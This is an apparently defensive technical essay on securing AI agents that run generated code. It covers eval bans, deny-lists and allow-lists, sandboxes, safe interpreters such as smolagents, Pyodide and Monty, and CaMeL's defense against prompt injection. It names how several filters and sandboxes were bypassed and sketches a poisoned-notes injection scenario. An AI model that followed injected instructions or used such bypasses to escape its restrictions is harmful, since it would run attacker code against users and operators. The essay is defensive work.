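Web developers argued about eval long before agents existed, and their experience gives some idea of how disruptive a ban would be. In March 2011, Richards and colleagues used a modified browser to record how websites called eval. They interacted by hand with the 100 most popular sites and automatically loaded the 10,000 most popular, once without further input and once with random clicks. They recorded 550,358 calls. Of the sites tested by hand, 82% used eval, as did about half of the larger group.

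Many of the calls were unnecessary. The German news site heute.de, for instance, created a separate variable for each version of the Flash plugin, assembled the variables' names as text and used eval to read them. A single assignment could have replaced all of this. Other sites used eval to read JSON data, for which JavaScript had only recently gained a dedicated parser. On the hand-tested sites, 76% of the texts passed to eval belonged to categories that the researchers considered mostly replaceable with simpler features.

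A follow-up paper, *Eval begone!*, tested that judgment with a tool that helps programmers replace unneeded eval calls. The paper reports a success rate of over 97% on logs from the 100 most popular websites. The researchers also used the tool to remove eval from a real site.

Even so, Richards and colleagues concluded that removing eval from the language would not be a solution, though they had hoped to show that it would. Some sites needed eval to load libraries without delaying the page, or to generate code. Difficult uses were also widespread, since 53 of the 100 hand-tested sites had at least one call that fitted none of the researchers' categories. A ban can therefore cause trouble on half of all sites even when a high share of calls can be replaced. Both studies describe old websites, so their percentages are a poor guide to what agents write now.

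The 2011 study also found that eval accounted for only a minority of the code that sites created while running, so a ban on eval alone would have missed most of it. On the hand-tested sites, the Function constructor was the most common way to create such code.

Browsers now enforce a broader ban through Content Security Policy, a set of restrictions that a site sends along with its pages. A minimal policy can be one line:

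```text
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'
```

A Content Security Policy (CSP) can tell the browser to load scripts only from the site itself. Such a policy also disables eval, the Function constructor and timers that are given code as text. According to MDN's *CSP*, a reference for web developers, these features work only if the policy includes the keyword 'unsafe-eval'. A page without a policy can use eval freely.

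An early specification by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, included the principle that "code will not be created from strings". It required browsers to block timers that were given text to run as code, but not timers that were given an ordinary function. The browser applies the rule when the call is made, so enforcement doesn't depend on a scanner recognizing eval in the source code.

Some sites have had difficulty complying. Dropbox reported that its policy still had to allow 'unsafe-eval', which left a way for injected text to run as code. A WordPress user found that the editor in a clean installation failed under a policy without the keyword, because the editor called the Function constructor. CentralCSP, a company that sells tools for managing such policies, traces part of the problem to web frameworks that compile page templates in the visitor's browser. Developers can usually avoid this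 by compiling the templates before publishing the site.

Two features of the web's ban would also be useful for agents. First, a site can run a policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything, to see what it would break. A team could likewise apply a new rule to last month's generated scripts and count how many legitimate ones it would have stopped. Second, the web standard now includes a narrower exception, 'trusted-types-eval', which permits eval only for text that has passed through a checking function defined by the site. This again concentrates the risk in one place.

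W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes the policy as an extra layer of defense, not a replacement for validating input. The same applies to a ban on eval in an agent.

### Replacing eval in a calculator

A calculator is a good example because it is a common tool for agents and tempts developers to use eval. The shortest version has two lines:

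```python
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

`eval` answers `12 * 7 + 5` correctly, but it also runs any other expression the model sends. A common partial fix is to call `eval` with Python's built-in functions removed. Real Python, a tutorial site, says this helps guard against accidents but is not a sandbox, because the code can still reach those functions in other ways.

A better candidate is literal_eval from Python's ast module. Despite its name, it doesn't run code. It reads values written in Python's notation, such as numbers, text and lists, and rejects variables and function calls:

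```python
import ast

def calculate(text):
    return ast.literal_eval(text)
```

The version that uses ast.literal_eval is much safer, but it can't calculate. It returns 42 for the text 42 and raises an error for 12 * 7. It used to accept some sums, as Bieber (2017) reported, because it had to read complex numbers, which Python writes with a plus sign. Storchaka (2018) recorded a change that made the function stricter in *ast.literal_eval supports non-literals in Python 3*, and 1 + 1 now fails too.

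A contributor to the Python bug tracker explained that literal_eval restricts arithmetic because a simple version without that restriction would let a very short input use practically unlimited processor time and memory. For example, a few nested powers can produce a number with hundreds of millions of digits. Even with the restriction, literal_eval can crash a program if the input is large or deeply nested, so the input still needs a length limit.

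The calculator therefore needs an evaluator of its own. This one accepts numbers and four operators:

```python
 1  import ast
 2  import operator
 3
 4  OPERATORS = {
 5      ast.Add: operator.add,
 6      ast.Sub: operator.sub,
 7      ast.Mult: operator.mul,
 8      ast.Div: operator.truediv,
 9  }
10
11  def evaluate(node):
12      if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
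13          return node.value
14      if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
15          left = evaluate(node.left)
16          right = evaluate(node.right)
17          return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](left, right)
18      raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")
19
20  def calculate(text):
21      if len(text) > 200:
22          raise ValueError("expression too long")
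23      return evaluate(ast.parse(text.strip(), mode="eval").body)
```

Line 23 parses the text into a syntax tree. The word "eval" there only sets the parser to read a single expression. A program can compile such a tree into runnable code, as the Python documentation's *ast* page explains, but this calculator instead examines the tree and does the arithmetic itself.

For 12 * 7 + 5, the top of the tree is an addition, with the multiplication on its left and the number 5 on its right. The evaluator works out the left side first and gets 84, then adds 5 and returns 89. If the text contains a function call, a variable or quoted text, that node matches neither line 12 nor line 14, so the evaluator reaches line 18 and stops. This is an allow-list, so the developer doesn't have to think of every dangerous construct in advance.

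| Text from the model | eval | literal_eval | The small evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 12 * 7 + 5 | 89 | Error | 89 |
| [1, 2] | A list | A list | Error |
| -5 + 8 | 3 | Error | Error |
| A call that deletes a file | Deletes the file | Error | Error |

The fourth row shows a defect in the evaluator. Python treats the minus sign before a number as a separate kind of node, which the evaluator doesn't recognize. A developer can fix this with two more lines of code. Rejecting a harmless request is annoying but much less serious than running a harmful one.

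The length limit on line 21 restricts both the nesting and the size of the result. With only these four operators, 200 characters can't produce a whole number of more than a few hundred digits. An exponent operator would break that guarantee, so it would need its own limit. Division by zero still raises an error, which the agent should return to the model as an ordinary failed calculation.

A developer who needs more mathematics can use an existing library such as asteval, which also walks through a syntax tree but supports a much larger part of Python. Its documentation reports that it was about four times slower than Python in preliminary tests, and claims only that it avoids all the exploits its developers know about. Every added feature gives an attacker more to work with, so the small evaluator is a better choice for a tool that only adds up invoices.

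A model told only to remove eval could comply by switching to exec. It is more useful to specify the input the tool should accept, in this case numbers and four operators.

### Uses that a ban makes harder

Some programs, such as data analysis notebooks, interactive consoles and programming courses, exist to run code that their users type. An agent asked to build one has to include an interpreter. The realistic options are to run the users' code in a sandbox and to record the exception to the ban where a reviewer will see it.

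Other programs need to evaluate only a small language, such as the formulas users type into a spreadsheet. An agent building a spreadsheet could support formulas with one line of eval, while writing a formula parser takes more work and can introduce its own bugs. The parser is still safer, because a bug in one that accepts only numbers and cell names will usually produce a wrong result, whereas a mistake in handling eval can let an attacker take control of the program.

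How disruptive a ban on eval would be also depends on the language. *What We Eval in the Shadows* (Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues, 2021) analyzed more than 49 million calls to eval in scripts from 15,401 packages for R, a language popular in statistics, and found eval more pervasive in R than earlier research had found it in JavaScript. R programmers often use eval to evaluate a condition against the columns of a table, and standard functions do this internally. Banning direct calls in generated scripts is feasible in R, but disabling eval throughout the language would break much ordinary data analysis.

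Python has a milder version of the same problem. Its standard dataclasses module, which saves programmers from writing repetitive code, builds functions as text and runs them with exec. A scan of the agent's script would not flag this, but an interpreter with exec removed might fail as soon as the script used the module.

A ban on eval can also block harmless code. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, model.eval() switches a neural network from training mode to evaluation mode and does not run text as code. A rule that matches every function named eval would flag a large share of the machine-learning scripts an agent writes. The rule should therefore distinguish Python's built-in eval from methods with the same name.

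## Do filters on dangerous calls and commands hold?

A ban on eval is a very short deny-list, which forbids what it names and permits everything else. Many agent frameworks filter generated code with a deny-list, an allow-list (which permits only what it names), or both. They search a script for dangerous calls and imports, and if they find none, they pass it to the ordinary Python interpreter or the shell. After that, the filter has no influence on what the code does, whereas a safe interpreter, such as the one in the agent library smolagents, keeps controlling what the code does while it runs.

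### Why a list of names is weak in Python

A deny-list meant to stop generated scripts from deleting files would have to name every function that can delete them. Python's standard library has several, and other libraries add their own. If the developer misses one, an attacker can use it.

Even a complete list of banned names would not be enough, because Python treats functions as objects, which a program can store in a variable or reach through other objects. The same function can therefore have several names, and a filter that looks for one of them misses the others.

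Permitted libraries also import other libraries. A data analysis library has to open files, so it imports modules that deal with the operating system. Any script that uses the library may then be able to reach these modules without importing them itself.

A program can also work out a name while it runs, and ordinary scripts often do, such as when they pick the column a user asked about. A filter that examines the text beforehand can't check a name that doesn't exist yet, which is the same problem eval causes for a scanner.

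An allow-list deals with forgotten names much better, because its mistakes have different consequences:

| | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| The developer forgets an entry | A dangerous call runs | A harmless call fails |
| A library gains a new function | Scripts can use it at once | Scripts can't use it until someone approves it |
| Who is likely to notice a mistake | An attacker | A user whose script stopped working |
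| Typical weakness | Another route to the same function | A permitted item that can do more than the developer realized |

An allow-list of modules is weaker than it looks, as the last row shows, because even a short list admits everything inside each module. A developer could instead approve individual functions, but a data analysis library has hundreds of them, and some that analysts need can read files or fetch web pages. The calculator that accepts only numbers and four operators avoids this problem because its language is tiny.

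### PandasAI's sanitizer

PandasAI is a Python library that answers questions about data, such as which five countries had the highest sales. A language model writes Python code to answer the question, and the library runs that code on the data. To make this safer, the library included a sanitizer that filtered the code for dangerous operations before running it.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses, came across the library in an internal analytics tool. The team showed that a crafted prompt could make the model write code that passed the sanitizer and then ran commands on the computer. As described above, the main gap was that the sanitizer trusted certain libraries that had imported others it did not trust.

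An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first set of fixes on July 16. On November 20, the maintainers confirmed that these fixes stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration that got past the fixes. The vulnerability received its public number, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025, almost two years after the first report.

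The July fix did what the maintainers said it did, but blocking one reported example is weak evidence that a filter works. Python usually has several other routes to the same result, and someone has to look for those too.

The maintainers later added a sandbox extension, which runs the generated code in a container, and a checker based on a language model. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a notice from a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists versions up to 2.4.3 as affected. According to CERT/CC, the maintainers also added settings that let users choose a suitable level of security. Users have to turn on the sandbox themselves, and those who don't still depend on checks of the code itself.

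### PALChain's incomplete fix

LangChain, the framework whose calculator ran model output with exec, had a similar problem in 2023 with PALChain, a component that has a language model write short programs to solve problems. The developers released a fix after a vulnerability in PALChain became public as CVE-2023-36258. NVD's *CVE-2023-44467 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that attackers could bypass this fix because PALChain's code did not prohibit one of Python's ways of importing a module. Wiz's *CVE-2023-44467* adds that an attacker could exploit the flaw through prompt injection. Version 0.0.306 fixed the flaw.

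The omission is surprising because imports are among the first things a filter on Python code should control. But deny-lists typically fail this way, and here one missing entry was enough to let any code run.

In these cases, competent developers who knew about a weakness and were trying to fix it still left a way to get past the filter. This is good reason not to rely on a filter alone when an attacker can influence the code. The cases don't show how often filters fail, because vulnerability databases record only the filters that someone defeated.

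### NVIDIA's argument for isolation

NVIDIA argues that a sandbox should be the security boundary, with filters as a supporting layer. If an outsider can influence what the model reads, the resulting code deserves no more trust than the outsider does. A filter would have to anticipate every harmful form that code could take, while a sandbox limits what the code can reach, whatever form it takes.

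NVIDIA also wants a separate sandbox for each run, so that a successful attack affects only one session or user. If everyone's scripts ran in the same container, one user's malicious code could read another user's data without leaving the sandbox.

Sandboxes can fail too. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, generated code could leave its sandbox through a file transfer function that the developers had exposed by accident. NVIDIA's description of sandboxing as the only reliable boundary is therefore too strong if it means that any sandbox will do. Still, a well-configured sandbox is more reliable than a filter, which an attacker can get past just by writing the same program another way. Escaping the sandbox requires a flaw in it or in something connected to it, and a developer can keep those connections few.

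A filter is still worth keeping, because it takes little effort and is much better at stopping accidents than attacks. Suppose an agent tidies up before analyzing some data and mistakenly writes a script that deletes the only copy of last year's sales data. Nobody is trying to hide anything, so the script will probably call an ordinary delete function by its usual name, which a filter can catch. A sandbox won't help if the sales data are inside it and the script has permission to change them.

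A filter also records which line of a script triggered it. If a script that should only add up sales tries to open a network connection, the team can find the line responsible and has a reason to check what the agent had been reading. The sandbox might block the same connection, but its log may not show which line caused it.

NVIDIA says that filters reduce opportunistic attacks, but warns that relying on them alone creates a false sense of security. A team can avoid this by deciding what to put in the sandbox as if it had no filter. If a malicious script could do unacceptable damage there, the team should remove the passwords, restrict the network or supply a copy of the data, rather than rely on adding more names to the deny-list.

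### How Langflow's validator ran the code it was checking

Checking code can also create a vulnerability. Langflow is a popular web application for building agents by connecting components, and its users can edit the Python code behind each component. Sunkavally (2025) reported in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that a feature that checked submitted code for errors executed part of that code, and that anyone who could reach the server could use the feature without logging in.

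The validator began safely by parsing the code into a syntax tree and picking out the imports and function definitions. It then tested each import by importing the module, and each definition by compiling it and passing it to exec. This may have looked harmless, because defining a function doesn't run the instructions inside it. But Python does run some parts of a definition immediately, including any call that supplies a default value:

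```python
def export_report(day=latest_business_day()):
    return load_report(day)
```

Python calls latest_business_day as soon as it reaches the first line, even if nothing uses export_report. The same applies to decorators, which are expressions placed above a function to modify it. Langflow's validator executed the definitions, so it also executed whatever its visitors had put in those places.

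The vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248, became public in April 2025, when more than 500 Langflow servers were visible on the internet. According to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5. A researcher at the security company Qualys told SC Media that attackers had already used the flaw to take control of servers and mine cryptocurrency.

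The first fix only required users to log in before using the validator. Sunkavally pointed out that logged-in users could still exploit the flaw, but that they could already run code on the server, because Langflow allows this by design and had no sandbox. On that view, a login was enough. IBM, which now publishes Langflow's security bulletins, took a stricter view in 2026 and rated the remaining problem as high as 9.9 out of 10. IBM's view is more convincing, because an administrator may want some users to build workflows without being able to run commands on the server, and nobody expects code to run when they only ask to validate it.

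The real repair came more than a year after the first one:

| Langflow version | What changed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.0 | The validator required a login | It still ran parts of the submitted code |
| 1.9.0 | New restrictions applied to custom components | They did not cover the validator |
| 1.10.1 | The validator compiled code without running it | A separate deny-list was incomplete |

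IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) describes the change in version 1.10.1. IBM published *Langflow OSS Authenticated Remote Code Execution (RCE) vulnerability* (2026) in April and corrected its list of affected versions and its advice in October, so some teams may have followed the original bulletin and kept a vulnerable validator. IBM's *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) concerns the same feature and credits another researcher, so at least three people reported the remaining flaw after the login fix.

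The general rule is that a static check must never run what it checks. Python makes this easy for a syntax check:

```python
def check_syntax(text):
    compile(text, "submitted code", "exec")
```

The word "exec" here only means that Python should parse the code as a whole program. The compile function raises an error if the syntax is wrong, but it doesn't run the program.

Such a check can't confirm that the imports will work, which was one purpose of Langflow's validator. Importing a module to test it runs the module's code, which also breaks the rule. A validator can instead check whether a package is installed without loading it. A team that needs to know whether the import succeeds has to try it in a sandbox and treat the attempt as dynamic analysis.

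The rule is particularly important for agents because the checker often runs outside the sandbox, in the main program that holds the passwords. If the checker executes a script there, an attacker gets more access than if the agent had sent the script straight to the sandbox. Developers can also break the rule without noticing. For example, the Python test runner pytest imports test files to find out which tests they contain, so a command meant only to list an agent's new tests runs some of the agent's code.

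The deny-list in the table applied to Langflow's public workflows, which people can use without logging in. According to OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, before version 1.9.0 anyone could submit Python code with a request to build such a workflow, and the server would run it. Langflow also had a function meant to reject public workflows containing components that execute code, but its deny-list omitted several such components, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026). Users had to upgrade to version 1.10.2.

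This list was much easier to write than a list of dangerous Python functions, because all the components were part of Langflow itself, but it was still incomplete. An allow-list of components approved for public use would have blocked the forgotten ones by default.

### How coding agents check shell commands

Shell commands are easier to filter than scripts because they are usually shorter and many begin with the name of the program they start. Plain text searches still cause false matches, as they do with eval. A filter that searches for rm, the command that deletes files, would also block "npm run format" because "format" contains those letters. A filter that checks only the start of a command would approve a harmless command with a harmful one added after it.

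Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex avoid both mistakes by parsing commands before applying their rules. Suppose a team wants its agent to run tests and prepare changes freely, ask before sending changes to the shared repository, and never use rm. The settings for Claude Code could be:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git add *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(rm *)"]
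  }
}
```

Bash is the name of the shell, and the asterisk stands for any further text. The equivalent rules for Codex are:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern=["npm", "test"], decision="allow")
prefix_rule(pattern=["git", "add"], decision="allow")
prefix_rule(pattern=["git", "push"], decision="prompt")
prefix_rule(pattern=["rm"], decision="forbidden")
```

Both agents split a simple chain of commands into its parts and check each part separately. The two sets of rules therefore produce the same results:

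| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| npm test | Runs without a prompt |
| git add . && npm test | Runs without a prompt, because the rules allow both parts |
| npm test && git push | Asks a person, because of the second part |
| git add . && rm -r build | Blocked, because of the second part |

If several rules match, Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition. OpenAI's *Rules* describes Codex as similarly applying the strictest matching decision.

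In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a command run without a prompt. In Codex, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so an overly broad rule removes the sandbox's protection too. OpenAI calls Codex's rules experimental.

The program, not the model, enforces the rules in either case. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt can influence what Claude tries to do but can't change what Claude Code permits. This helps against prompt injection, because an attacker's text may persuade the model to attempt a forbidden command but has no effect on the rule.

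### Rules for arguments

The name of a program is often not enough to judge a command. The find command normally searches for files, but with certain options it deletes them. Claude Code therefore treats find as read-only and runs it without approval, but asks a person first if the command includes an option that deletes files, writes them or starts another program. When a command saves its output to a file, Claude Code also checks whether the agent has permission to edit that file.

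Developers have to take similar care with their own rules. A rule that allows every git command covers far more than one that allows "git log", which only displays a project's history. A rule that allows a program designed to start other programs is broader still. For devbox, which runs commands in a prepared development environment, Anthropic recommends allowing a specific command such as "devbox run npm test", because a rule that allows everything after "devbox run" would permit any command.

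Rules about a command's arguments work less well when they try to limit where the command connects. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and gives the example of a rule that limits a download command to one website. The rule can fail to match if the command is written slightly differently. Anthropic suggests denying general download commands and giving the agent a dedicated tool for fetching web pages, with a list of permitted sites. The tool receives the address in a separate field, so the filter doesn't have to find it in a shell command. If the restriction must be reliably enforced, Anthropic recommends also limiting network access in the sandbox.

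To catch badly written rules, Codex lets developers attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and checks those examples when it loads the rules. OpenAI also provides a command that shows how the rules would apply to a given command. The rules are written in Starlark, a language similar to Python that Codex can run without touching any files, so loading rules can't itself do damage.

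### Commands that the rules don't settle

Some commands are too complicated for a filter to check. Claude Code asks a person about any command that its parser can't completely make sense of, even one that appears only to read files. It also always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It treats a script with features such as variables, wildcards or loops as one command, so permission for "git add" doesn't extend to a complicated script that includes it.

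When a file is a link to another file, Claude Code also checks the rules for both locations. It allows reading the file only if the rules allow both locations, and blocks it if they prohibit either one.

Asking a person to approve a command works only if that person reads the request. According to slides from a UT Austin course on agents, approval settings are where "prompt fatigue" arises and where developers can fix it. OpenAI tries to limit prompts for its own engineers by letting common harmless commands, such as those that only display a pull request, run without approval. It blocks certain dangerous commands or requires approval for them.

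Claude Code and Codex can both turn an approval into a permanent rule. This saves time, but a hasty approval then applies to every later session. When someone permanently approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, so the person doesn't have to approve that part again in another chain. Codex may suggest a rule itself, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

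Even a perfect reading of a command misses much of what the command will do. For example, "python report.py" runs whatever code is in report.py, a file that the agent may have written a minute earlier. Anthropic therefore states that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" that the rule names. It refers users to the sandbox for limits on file and network access that don't depend on how a command is worded.

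A guide from the University of Vermont explains how Claude Code's rules differ from the sandbox. Claude Code checks the rules itself before a command starts. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and its limits also apply to every program the command starts. But the sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so the rules have to protect sensitive files from that tool. Users can also widen the sandbox's read access in their own settings, but they can't lift a deny rule set by an administrator.

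An organization that wants to protect a folder of passwords therefore needs both the sandbox, to stop scripts from opening the folder, and the deny rule, to stop the agent's own file reader from doing so. Claude Code also has a mode that skips the permission prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container, where the agent can't cause damage.

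## What is a safe interpreter, and can it track untrusted data?

The calculator that accepts only numbers and four operators is a tiny safe interpreter, because it runs text written by a model but lets that text use very little of Python. Most agents need more, such as loops, functions and a few tools for reading files or sending messages. Developers can extend the calculator's method to most of Python, run nearly all of Python inside an isolated virtual machine, or write a new interpreter for a smaller version of the language.

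Developers build safe interpreters because code is an efficient way for an agent to act. The software company Pydantic had an agent compare the weather in London and Paris using three tools. Calling the tools in the usual way took four exchanges with the model and 12.2 seconds. When the model wrote a script that called them, the task took two exchanges and 9.1 seconds.

### An evaluator for most of Python

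Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, develops smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python. These agents run their scripts in LocalPythonExecutor by default. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that this executor parses a script into a syntax tree and carries out each operation itself, as the calculator does. It raises an error on any operation its developers haven't defined and any import that isn't on an allow-list. It also caps the number of elementary operations, which stops endless loops.

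Hugging Face also made the executor inspect every value that an operation returns. The executor can therefore recognize a dangerous function itself, whatever name the script used to get it, even a name computed at run time.

The weak point is that the executor is a Python program running in the agent's own process. The script's lists and functions are ordinary Python objects, with links to the rest of Python, and the executor has to guard every link. It missed some in 2025:

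| | CVE-2025-5120 | CVE-2025-9959 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Permitted modules and functions gave access to forbidden ones | Incomplete checks on special attributes, which connect an object to Python's internals |
| Severity out of 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Fixed in version | 1.17.0 | 1.21.0 |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), the first flaw let attackers run any code on the host despite checks before and during the run. NIST's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail* (2025) adds that an attacker could exploit the second through prompt injection. Such an attack can therefore succeed with a trustworthy model if it reads a web page containing malicious instructions. Hugging Face's tutorial had argued in early 2025 that the attack would require a compromised model, which it considered unlikely with well-known providers.

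Hugging Face's documentation now gives conflicting descriptions of the executor. *Python code executors*, the reference page for version 1.25.0, calls it "suitable for running untrusted code". The tutorial calls it only a first layer of security and "certainly not watertight", and recommends isolating the code from the local environment. A later version of the tutorial warns that no solution is completely safe.

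The tutorial's description fits the executor's security record much better. In *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), JFrog, which found the second flaw, advises against using the local executor for these agents at all. Snyk's vulnerability database entry *smolagents@1.25.0* still lists a code-injection flaw in the executor. The executor is therefore useful for catching accidents, or as an extra layer inside a container, but shouldn't be the only barrier against an attacker.

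Users can also weaken a safe interpreter by adding modules to the allow-list. The security consultancy NCC Group recommends against this. If an agent needs a database or an internet service, a developer should write a separate tool for it with its own restrictions.

### Python inside WebAssembly

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that browsers run inside their sandbox. Scripts can use nearly all of Python, including eval, and many existing packages. Pyodide doesn't need to block access to Python's internals, because a script that reaches them is still inside the sandbox. The kind of mistake behind the two smolagents flaws would therefore do much less damage in Pyodide.

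NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* suggests running generated code, such as a script that draws a chart, in the user's own browser. A harmful script then runs on the device of the person who asked for it instead of on a shared server, and the browser keeps it away from local files. Pyodide, which runs Python in the browser, also lets that code call the page's JavaScript, so the developer should use a separate page that has no access to the user's login or private data.

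An agent that runs without an open browser needs another host. Version 1.20.0 of smolagents added an executor that combines Pyodide with Deno, which runs JavaScript outside the browser with only the permissions a developer lists. Hugging Face's *New in smolagents v1.20.0* described the executor as an initial version with known limitations. JFrog suggests using it in place of the local executor.

Pyodide took 2.8 seconds to start in Pydantic's measurements. An application can avoid this delay by keeping a copy running, but then it has to make sure that one user's script can't leave anything behind for the next user's.

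### Pydantic's Monty

Pydantic wrote Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, from scratch in the programming language Rust. A script starts with no access to files, the network or the computer's settings. It can reach the outside world only through functions that the developer supplies, so a team can see what its agent could do by reading a short list of those functions. However, Monty doesn't run third-party packages, and Pydantic says it probably never will. A developer who wants scripts to use a data analysis library has to wrap the necessary parts in functions.

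In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a spring release of the interpreter. Claude Code found that unsupported features generally produced clean errors and did not give scripts access to the host. An agent can read such an error and rewrite its script, so a language with few features is less of a nuisance for a model than for a person.

Pydantic offered a reward for breaking out of Monty, and someone did so in less than 48 hours. Pydantic traced the escape to two bugs: Monty's memory cleanup could discard an object that a script was still using, and a small part of the interpreter that bypassed Rust's safety checks relied on this never happening. Version 0.0.16 corrected the cleanup. Nearly 1.5 million requests revealed only one such flaw, which gives Pydantic confidence, but the speed of the escape is more informative than the number of requests because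 many may have tried the same ideas.

Nobody escaped in the second round, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, and the final round ran through August 2026. By then Monty had moved out of the agent's process into a separate worker process. A crash now stops only the worker, and the agent can shut down a worker that hangs. Monty can also run on another machine, so even a successful escape doesn't reach the computer running the agent.

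Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on November 24 and labels it stable enough for production. It can check the types in each script before running the script. This would catch a script that passes a number where a tool expects text, but not one that passes the wrong person's email address.

| | smolagents' local executor | Pyodide | Monty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scripts can use | Much of Python and permitted modules | Nearly all of Python and many packages | A subset of Python and functions the developer supplies |
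| Start-up | No separate start | About 2.8 seconds | 0.004 milliseconds in an early version |
| What the team must trust | Every check in the executor and every permitted module | The WebAssembly runtime and the permissions it grants | The interpreter's own code and the supplied functions |

Pydantic measured both times while Monty still ran inside the agent's process, so the current version may start more slowly. For comparison, Pydantic gives 195 milliseconds for a Docker container and about a second for a commercial sandbox service.

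### A permitted tool and the wrong recipient

None of these interpreters would block a script that used a permitted email tool to send a confidential report to a stranger. To catch that, the interpreter has to track where the address came from.

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Email the quarterly report to our client. The address is in the project notes." Outside contractors can edit the notes, so a malicious one could add an instruction for the agent or replace the client's address.

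CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, deals with these two attacks separately. It uses two language models and its own Python interpreter. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes the whole program in advance, here in simplified form:

```python
1  notes = read_file("project-notes.txt")
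2  address = ask_reader("Find the client's email address", notes)
3  report = read_file("quarterly-report.pdf")
4  send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

On line 2, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't follow an instruction in the notes to send five other files to someone. At worst it returns a wrong value. The program contains only one call to send_email, and nothing in the notes can add another.

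The fixed program doesn't help if the attacker has replaced the address. The agent does exactly what the privileged model planned and sends the report to the attacker. CaMeL's defense here is taint tracking at run time. Its interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and passes the labels on when the program computes one value from others:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
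|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that outsiders can edit | Staff and contractors |
| address | The same file, through the quarantined model | Staff and contractors |
| report | A file that only staff can edit | Staff and the client |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a rule that stops an email containing private data if the recipient has no permission to read that data. The choice of policy determines what happens on line 4:

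| Policy for send_email | Client's real address | Attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Sends the report | Sends the report |
| The address must come from a trusted source | Blocks the email | Blocks the email |
| The recipient must have permission to read the report | Sends the report | Blocks the email |

The second policy blocks a legitimate email because both addresses come from the same file and so have the same label, which records where a value came from but not whether it is correct. The third policy gives the right result in both cases, but only because someone had already recorded that the client may read the report. Otherwise the agent would have to ask a person, who could confirm the address without looking at it closely.

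### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests whether agents can do their work while resisting injected instructions. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 70 tools, in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts that share at 67%.

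Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialists. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The attacks succeeded this often:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
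| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers configured no policies, so the improvement came entirely from writing the program before reading untrusted data. This is good evidence for the two-model design, but the experiment didn't test whether labels would catch a replaced address.

The benchmark also left little room for CaMeL to improve the strongest models' results. Those models may still need the defense, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested.

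### How labels go missing

In the email program, the notes affect the address directly, because the quarantined model copies text out of them. Data can also influence a program without being copied. Suppose an agent decides whether to pay an invoice:

```python
pay = True
if "dispute" in notes:
    pay = False
```

The value of pay contains no text from the notes but depends on them completely. This is a flow through branching, and CaMeL's interpreter tracks it only in part. If the notes contain the word "dispute", the program runs the third line and the interpreter labels pay as untrusted. If they don't, the program skips that line and pay keeps its trusted label, even though the notes determined its value in this case too. A contractor could delete the word, and a policy that checks pay would not detect the change.

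Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identified this gap and designed a small language for agents that avoids it. Every step of a computation passes on the labels of all the values it used, including the condition of a branch. They gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted inputs can't influence trusted results except by keeping the program from finishing. A developer can still mark an untrusted value as trusted, for example after a person has confirmed an address, but only with an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find.

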